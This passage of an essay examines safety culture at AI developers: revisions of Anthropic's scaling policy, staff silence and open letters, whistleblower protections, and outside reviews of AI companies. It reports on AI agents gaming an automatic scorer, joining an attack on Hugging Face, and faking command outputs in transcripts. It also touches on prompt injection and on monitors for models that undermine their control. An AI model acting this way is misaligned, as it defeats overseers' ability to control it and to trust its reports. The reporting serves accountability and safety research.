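The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Competition and self-written rules are public facts, but cases in which a developer relaxed a safeguard because the last model had caused no trouble are much harder to find. Barkett and colleagues also mention important differences from the older disasters. Engineers could measure a worn seal, while it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a problem. AI developers also know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did, although that knowledge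 may not protect them.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied the idea to AI products. He was concerned about **prompt injection**, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads. Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his warning that companies let systems act on unreliable output and gradually stop checking it because "it worked last time". Rehberger offers no data, but his argument describes false assurance more directly than any safety framework does. A company could check for it by tracking how many actions its AI systems take without human approval and how well they resist attack. The company is relying on luck if the number of those actions rises but resistance does not improve.

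### Does each revision follow safety news or competition?

Barkett and colleagues admit that rewritten policies could reflect either learning or drift, and suggest a way to tell them apart. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and should qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive, and firm up the exceptions for competitors' actions.

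Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to examine, because version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what changed each time and usually why.

| Version | Direction | Anthropic's stated reason | What came before or alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Mostly looser: full tests every six months instead of three, and a wider exception for rivals | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late |
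| 2.1, March 2025 | Mixed: a new weapons threshold, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels | No particular event given |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Looser: a security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk | Anthropic first applied the standard that month |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | One company cannot control the total risk, and tests are ambiguous | A threshold was getting hard to rule out, and rivals were advancing |
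| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Slightly stricter: Anthropic may pause in other cases too, and its trust gained a say over outside reviews | Readers found the wording on pauses unclear; none given for the trust | Outsiders had criticized version 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Mixed: Anthropic must disclose redactions, but need not show every employee the full Risk Reports | Some information was too sensitive to share so widely | Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its code |

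Version 3.3, in May 2026, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and it is hard to judge whether the new definition is stricter.

The two halves of the test often give different results. Anthropic changed its testing schedule after finding out something about testing, which looks like learning, but the change loosened the rule, which looks like drift. Companies can discover that a rule is too strict, and rushed safety tests are a problem, but missing a deadline by three days is a weak reason to double the interval between tests.

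Version 3.0 fits both explanations, since it followed ambiguous safety results as well as pressure from rivals. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified what would count as AI dramatically speeding up AI research. Steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. The change could be a sensible refinement, or it could mean that a model doing much of the research would not trigger the rule.

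The best evidence for drift comes from comparing the latest version of Anthropic's policy with the first. In 2023, Anthropic made an exception only for an emergency, such as a rogue state acting recklessly. In 2024, it extended the exception to any developer without equivalent safeguards, and in 2026 the behaviour of rivals became the main reason for the policy's structure. This is the entrenchment that Barkett and colleagues predict. But it is one trend at one company, and the same few people probably worked on several of the changes.

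Six rows are far too few to settle the question, especially when important events happen in the industry almost every month. Suppose rivals make a major announcement in two of every three months. If Anthropic chose its revision dates at random, an average of four of the six revisions would follow such an announcement within a month. The probability that all six would do so is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, so even a perfect match would be only modest evidence. Major safety findings are also frequent, and anyone filling in the last column afterward can choose the event that suits their theory.

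A fair test would need many more revisions, which could come from the 11 other companies that Williams and Freund count as having similar frameworks. Researchers could list the safety findings and competitive events in advance, then have people rate each changed clause as stricter or looser without knowing its date or the company's reasons.

### When stopping alone achieves little

Even a much larger study would not show whether a company that revises its commitments after competitive events is drifting, or has looked at its competitors, thought hard and deliberately changed its policy.

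Anthropic makes a serious argument for the second possibility. The total danger depends on every developer, so a careful company that stops while others continue could leave the world less safe. Dangerous models would still arrive, and Anthropic warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence over how others treat them.

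How much a pause achieves depends mostly on the company's lead. If a company pauses for six months while its closest rival is two months behind, dangerous abilities arrive at most two months later, and from a company it trusts less. If the rival is a year behind, the pause delays them by the full six months. Anthropic's new policy is consistent with this argument, since it promises a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, so the argument does not look like an excuse added afterwards.

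Many people who work on AI accept the premise that no company can slow down alone. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had said so explicitly in a petition for an international way to slow development. Williams and Freund also think the problem is real.

One weakness of the argument is that every developer can use it, which keeps them all in the prisoner's dilemma. It also counts only the time a pause would gain, not how the pause would affect other people's opinions. A costly pause by a leading company might persuade a government to act, although Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that it might persuade nobody. Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals, and such forecasts need regular checking.

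A company that believes this argument should also be campaigning hard for rules that bind everyone. Early in 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, which partly answers their criticism.

Functional stupidity is an unlikely explanation for the rewrite, because Anthropic questioned the central assumption of its policy, published its reasons and considered consequences well beyond the company. But careful reasons don't rule out drift, because NASA's engineers also had reasons each time they accepted more O-ring damage before the Challenger launch.

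Anthropic promised that its Risk Reports would acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If it keeps that promise, outsiders can check for drift by comparing successive reports. It would be a bad sign if later reports described the same danger in milder terms without new evidence or better safeguards.

### A six-week delay

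On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

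The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports Anthropic's view that one company stopping alone gains the world very little time.

But the delay was meant to do more than gain time. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft or an escape at Anthropic even if no rival slows down, and the forecasters' figure does not measure that benefit. The delay also weakens the claim that a company in this race can't risk stopping at all, since Anthropic judged that it could risk a six-week delay.

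Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It came 12 days after the MisAnthropic Statement and 11 days after Anthropic began selling shares, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety concerns, criticism or new money led to it. The policy did not require the delay, and Anthropic chose its timing and length. A company that can choose both will probably pause when doing so won't hurt its business much, but the promise Anthropic dropped in February was meant for times when a pause would seriously hurt it.

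## What AI company staff say, and what they keep to themselves

Outsiders know why Anthropic delayed its next model only because its chief executive wrote about it. They have a harder time finding out what the rest of an AI company's staff think. Contracts have stopped some employees from talking, and those who talk most freely have usually left the company.

### Contracts and other reasons for silence

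Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, said in a court declaration that OpenAI had forced people to sign and that the agreements lasted for life. He also accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of lying to staff about how much he had known about them (Fortune, 2025). Psychological safety doesn't remove this kind of restriction, because someone who feels comfortable criticizing a company can still be legally barred from doing so.

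In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few revelations. In the news article about the letter, one organizer, Daniel Kokotajlo, made a single specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. A commentator at CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, thought it "baffling" that the group wrote about non-disclosure agreements instead of the dangers of AI.

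The agreements may explain why the group said so little. Its letter would have been vague whether the signers had nothing alarming to report or had signed away the right to disclose it. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous terms after Vox reported on them.

People also keep quiet when no contract requires it. According to Fortune (2023), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton avoided criticizing any company while he worked for Google. He began warning the public about AI after he quit in 2023.

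### Why people who leave are a biased sample

Others have left Google after challenging it as employees. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of Meredith Whittaker, who had organized against the company's work on military drones, and Timnit Gebru, who had raised concerns about bias in large language models and their environmental impact.

The most widely read resignation so far came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

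Coxon gave a different explanation for each company. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which resembles functional stupidity. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were racing because they trusted their rivals even less, which is a deliberate choice.

Few people have worked at both companies, so the comparison is valuable, but it is one person's impression, and pluralistic ignorance can distort such impressions. The directors in Westphal and Bednar's study took their colleagues' silence for confidence, and a worried researcher at OpenAI could have similarly taken other people's calm for indifference. Six weeks before Coxon resigned, 330 OpenAI employees had signed a public statement about the danger of AI progress getting out of control.

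Public resignations can't show how common a worry is. Suppose that each year a tenth of a company's worried employees resign, and half of those explain why in public. Five public resignations in a year would then imply about 100 worried employees, who could be half of a staff of 200 or 2% of a staff of 5,000. Outsiders don't know the two rates, so even the 100 is a guess.

Former employees' public accounts can overstate or understate how worried a company's staff are. People who leave happy rarely write about it, so the public hears mostly from the unhappy ones, who may also describe the company more harshly than they would have a year earlier. But some people with the same worries stay because they need the salary, own shares or hope to do more good from inside.

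This time, two employees who had stayed agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both posts are evidence that at least some Anthropic staff can say alarming things without resigning first. However, both men lead teams, and Marks's remark may mean either that senior people worry more or that junior people worry as much and say less.

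### How criticism comes to feel out of place

Widder and colleagues studied people who had stayed. They recruited 16 people in four teams that already discussed the ethics of AI together. Two teams worked at an American technology company, one worked at a European streaming company, and one was a group of activists. Each team played a card game for 90 minutes, imagining what could go wrong with an invented AI product. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game compared with discussions at work.

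Few of the obstacles participants described involved threats. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for the things she felt most strongly about. She was not an engineer, and she doubted herself when an engineer seemed wrong: "he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". A participant at the other company described large meetings where someone showed off a new technology while the chat filled with praise and thumbs-up emojis.

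People also lost arguments about what was in scope. A concern could be dismissed because it belonged to another team, was an "edge case" or had no technical fix, even if nobody had shown it was mistaken. One participant's colleagues raised the climate impact of large language models, but nothing changed because the team had instructions to use them. The companies' own ethics questionnaires narrowed the discussion further by focusing on specific features, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, which left little room to ask whether anyone should build the system.

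This resembles functional stupidity more than fear, since people learn to think about how to build a product and leave others to decide whether to build it. A checklist can make it easier to raise the concerns it lists, but concerns missing from it are harder to raise. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers worried about being "labeled a troublemaker" but thought a checklist might make it more legitimate to raise the issues on it.

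AI developers' safety frameworks are also lists, mostly of familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. In 2025, OpenAI's release review likewise had no test for what bothered the company's testers about a ChatGPT update.

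The players spoke more freely during the game. One man told his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told them before, although the team built physical systems and often discussed safety. But people felt free to speak because nothing depended on the conversation. One participant had seen colleagues in ethics training discuss hypothetical cases freely, then become defensive as soon as the talk turned to their own projects.

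None of the teams worked at a company the researchers identified as a frontier developer, and 16 volunteers can't show how common these experiences are. Many teams the researchers approached were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive, so the most guarded workplaces are probably missing.

### Has anyone measured pluralistic ignorance in AI?

Some players learned they had misjudged each other. One had talked to only some of her colleagues about AI replacing workers, because she assumed the rest weren't interested. During the game she heard some of them speculate about wider questions for the first time, and realized how easy it had been to assume they thought differently from her. A woman at the other company said the game had helped her see "who my allies are in this fight".

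That sounds like pluralistic ignorance, but Widder and colleagues did not measure it. Julian Michael and colleagues did in their 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey. They asked researchers in natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, to give their own views and guess their colleagues' views. The researchers greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought scaling up existing methods could solve real-world problems, and they underestimated how many valued linguistic structure and work with other disciplines. One likely reason is that they heard most often from enthusiasts for scale.

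The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before ChatGPT, and many respondents have probably changed their minds about scale since. It also covered a research field, where contradicting a colleague is part of the job, rather than the staff of one company with a product to release. Correcting a group's misperception of what its members believe also doesn't show which of them are right. The believers in scale were a smaller minority than people thought, but developments since then have supported their view more than the majority's.

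Other surveys ask people for their own views, but not how they think their colleagues would answer. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

### 1,300 signatures

In July 2026, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

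The list had 1,134 names on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It soon passed 1,290 (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*), and by September it had more than 1,300.

Those are large numbers but small shares. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes, divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company:

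| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These are rough estimates, because not everyone keeps their LinkedIn profile up to date. The Google figure is probably too high, since the denominator seems to count only DeepMind staff, while some signers worked elsewhere at Google. The shares among senior researchers were surely much higher, because the list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders.

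The table doesn't show what share of staff are worried, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy, never seen the statement or feared the consequences. The signers also disagreed with each other. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another signer at OpenAI said he did not favour stopping. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. thezvi thinks the organizers kept the statement's wording ambiguous on purpose so that more people could sign, and praises them for it.

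Signing also took less courage because an employee who signed was agreeing with the boss. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may value their privacy, but that is a high share for an opinion the chief executive holds.

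### What a signature doesn't reveal about colleagues

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate. Something is **common knowledge** in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters because a person may be willing to act only if others will too. If a manager privately tells each of ten doubters that the other nine have doubts, each will know that all ten have doubts but may still wonder whether the others know it. A public list of names removes that uncertainty. The organizers of the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI had the same aim, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

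Schulman evidently thought that common knowledge was missing, but this doesn't establish that people had misjudged their colleagues. Suppose 40% of a company's staff want a way to slow down, and a quarter of them sign a statement saying so. The list of signatories will contain 10% of the staff whether everyone had guessed beforehand that 40% wanted this, which would mean no pluralistic ignorance, or that 5% did, which would mean a great deal. Only a survey taken before the list appeared could distinguish these cases.

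The growth of the list is weak evidence about whether many people had been holding back only because they thought they were alone. If they had, seeing 1,134 names should have led many more to sign, but the total rose by about 15% in the following six weeks. However, the organizers had probably approached the likeliest signers before the launch, and some people may have seen no point in adding another name.

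Even complete agreement with the statement would reveal little about a particular release. Worrying about the pace of the whole industry is now respectable at these companies. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slowdown, and that major developers backed it. Telling a manager that next Thursday's model should wait is different, because the delay would set back the speaker's own team but not its rivals. A company that wants to know whether its staff hold back such objections has to ask about that release.

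### The letter that 97% of staff signed

OpenAI's staff had signed a very different letter in November 2023, after the board fired Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman soon returned.

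Although 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the open letter, current and former employees later told Business Insider that not everyone who signed had meant it. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes one who called the threat "sort of a bluff". Another said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Investors had recently valued the company at $86 billion, and staff expected to sell some of their shares. According to Wccftech's summary of the same reporting, some employees had also felt pressure to sign.

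Helen Toner, a director who had voted to fire Altman, made a similar claim in 2024. She said that staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the company's destruction, and that many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others. The reports of pressure are plausible, but they remain unconfirmed because Toner was on the losing side of the dispute and the employees spoke anonymously.

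The evidence that employees signed the letter for financial reasons is stronger than the evidence that they were pressured, and it doesn't suggest that they secretly opposed Altman's return. Those who wanted him back to protect their shares were sincere about wanting him back. But they were bluffing about moving to Microsoft, and the letter overstated their support for Altman himself.

Still, a letter like this can create a false consensus as well as reveal a real one. When 747 of 770 people have signed, the 23 missing names are easy to notice, and each new signature makes it harder for the next person to refuse. Fewer than one in ten employees at each company in Trask's table signed the 2026 letter, so nobody stood out by not signing. A signature on that letter is therefore better evidence of the signer's own views than a signature on the earlier one.

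OpenAI's staff probably find it harder to judge each other's opinions now than they did then. The company has grown from 770 people to more than 10,000. Many of its earlier employees came from research or AI safety, but by 2024 it had hired hundreds of people from product, sales and marketing, according to Fortune (2024). Westphal and Bednar found that directors misjudged each other's opinions more on boards whose members had more varied backgrounds.

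### Legal protection

Staff at AI developers now have more legal protection than they did when "A Right to Warn" was published. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report and send them monthly updates on the company's response, which should help counter the belief that speaking up is pointless.

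The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide and stop companies from using contracts to make employees waive that protection.

These rules suit someone with evidence of serious danger or lawbreaking. They would have done little for the people in OpenAI's two cases. The testers of a ChatGPT update thought only that it felt slightly off, and the staff who saw agents using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach may not have thought it was catastrophic. SB 53 may not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with risk. Most early doubts are too vague to take to a regulator, so if people raise them at all, it will be inside the company.

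### What companies promise their own staff

Stelling and colleagues scored what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One criterion was risk culture, meaning whether a company builds awareness of risk into everyday work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for interviewing its engineers about early signs of danger and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50%, mainly for mandatory information security training.

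Several companies did much better on whether staff can speak up:

| Company | Speak-up score | What the company promised in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, a route to the board, and no non-disparagement terms that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Clear reporting channels, anonymity and a prompt response |
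| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels for concerns, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no promise against retaliation |

Stelling and colleagues write that eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, but the number can be seven at most, because the five companies in the table all scored above 10%. Either way, about half the companies promised their staff almost nothing.

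The scores measure what companies promise, not what happens to people who rely on those promises. xAI scored 75% here, but within a week of publishing its limit on lying, it decided that the limit didn't apply to its new coding model. A company can also treat its staff better than its framework requires. The scores are somewhat dated too, since Anthropic's covers the policy it had before its February 2026 rewrite.

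Even the best of these promises has a gap. Anthropic set up its anonymous channel for reports that the company had broken its own policy, so an employee who thinks the policy overlooks a danger, or that managers have read a rule too narrowly, has no clear breach to report. Participants in Widder and colleagues' study would call such a concern out of scope.

SB 53 could give some of these promises legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. But the law applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with it, so a promise to staff that appears only in Anthropic's voluntary policy may be no easier to enforce than the company's old promise to pause.

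## Outside reviewers and who controls them

An outside reviewer doesn't depend on the company for promotion and hasn't grown complacent after a run of successful releases, so in principle they could ask questions that staff are afraid to ask or no longer think of. But if the company chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and decides what the reviewer may see, the review may do little more than reassure it. The best evidence of this comes from factories in India.

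### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

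Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
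- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of the audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules made a false report about 80% less likely, which would bring the figure to roughly 6%. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

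Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. Their honesty therefore depended on the terms of the job, which are easier to change than the people doing it.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Gujarat's auditors also had two advantages that AI developers' reviewers mostly lack. A second team could measure the same chimney a few days later and get a comparable number. The audits also went to a regulator that could have a factory's electricity cut off, so managers had a reason to care what the auditor wrote.

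### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Gujarat's factories had to hire an outsider, but Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, acting as authorized representatives of the FAA, the regulator that was certifying the plane. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing and the FAA had worked together successfully for decades, and trust had replaced independent checks.

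Boeing had designed the aircraft's new flight-control software to rely on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly.

Some of the FAA's own engineers had raised concerns about the certification. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled them. More outside inspectors might therefore have made little difference without someone independent to make the final decision.

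One aircraft can't show how often this kind of delegation fails, and the FAA had relied on it through many years of safe flying. The FAA also had a practical reason to delegate that applies to AI as well, since the people who know most about a complicated system are usually the ones building it.

### The terms at AI developers

We can compare three recent arrangements by asking the questions that mattered in Gujarat. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members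 have company equipment and desks. In November, OpenAI agreed to assessments by four organizations. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | OpenAI, by agreement with them | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI, which must also approve each person |
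| Who pays? | No fee, but OpenAI supplied computing | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | No fee, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| What can they see? | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week | A wide range of internal tools and systems | A few models, selected tests and transcripts, and safety case documents |
| Who can cut the report? | OpenAI could redact it | Anthropic can redact it but not veto it | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |

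The reviewers are most independent on payment, because none of them loses a fee for writing something unwelcome. On the other questions, the company under review has most of the control. Nobody has arranged for a second team to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the work.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices, but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. To read the transcripts, they mostly used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had itself carried out about 5% of the agents' activity. In one case, the AI analyst did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. The investigators saw no evidence that the analyst had done this deliberately.

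Even so, METR and Redwood Research were able to report that around 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then identified a risk that the automatic scorer would reject the resulting answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

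The agents had also found a way to appear to run one command while running another. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs of this kind, although the ones the investigators saw were tests and easy to spot. This matters to any developer that relies on transcripts to know what its agents are doing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by OpenAI's own report, which he thought lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outside investigators' report far more revealing. OpenAI's report also drew on the investigators' work, so the difference between the two reports probably understates what the investigators contributed.

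But the agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. The investigators could therefore explain why an agent joined the attack, but had no mandate to ask why staff had let the test continue in June or to challenge the assumptions behind that decision.

METR had asked for a broader investigation than the one OpenAI accepted. METR's *Updates* lists a 28 July post on the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. The Decoder reported that METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and that OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". A root cause could just as easily lie outside the model's behavior, for example in who had the authority to stop a run.

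Barkett and colleagues suggest the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model. It investigates accidents independently of the FAA and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. An AI equivalent would need a legal right to records and interviews, so that the company could not choose which week the investigation covered.

### More access, more to redact

METR has worked with Anthropic on very different terms within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither and asked only for small changes. But the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

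The METR team with employee-like access saw much more, but it could publish a much smaller share of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

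So the number of redactions is a poor measure of a reviewer's independence, since reviewers who have seen nothing secret have nothing to redact. METR's freedom to disclose the redactions and say which of its conclusions depended on them is more useful, because readers then know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

But they are still taking METR's word, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Anthropic could let a second outside team see the same evidence and publish only whether that team agreed with METR, which would reveal nothing useful to a competitor.

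### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that Anthropic had pledged. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, offered less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it did not keep Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

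Each assessor will study a different subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to align and control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the tests meant to detect deception and reward hacking. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work, and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

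The limits on talking to staff are the most serious for judging whether a company has stopped questioning itself. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

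These rules might work for facts, such as the date of an alert, but they will work badly for employees' doubts. A company can hardly certify that an engineer felt uneasy, and the engineer may not want managers to know about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

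OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the list. The full reports may show how often it agrees, since Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused.

OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before anyone publishes them. This is one of seven principles for assessors that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that finding does not help an attacker.

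### Auditors under the White House Accord

OpenAI and Anthropic are also acting on a political commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both signed in September 2026. In it, companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its four assessments as fulfilling that promise, and he thinks they plausibly do. But there are no agreed standards for such assessments, so outsiders can't easily tell what would break the promise.

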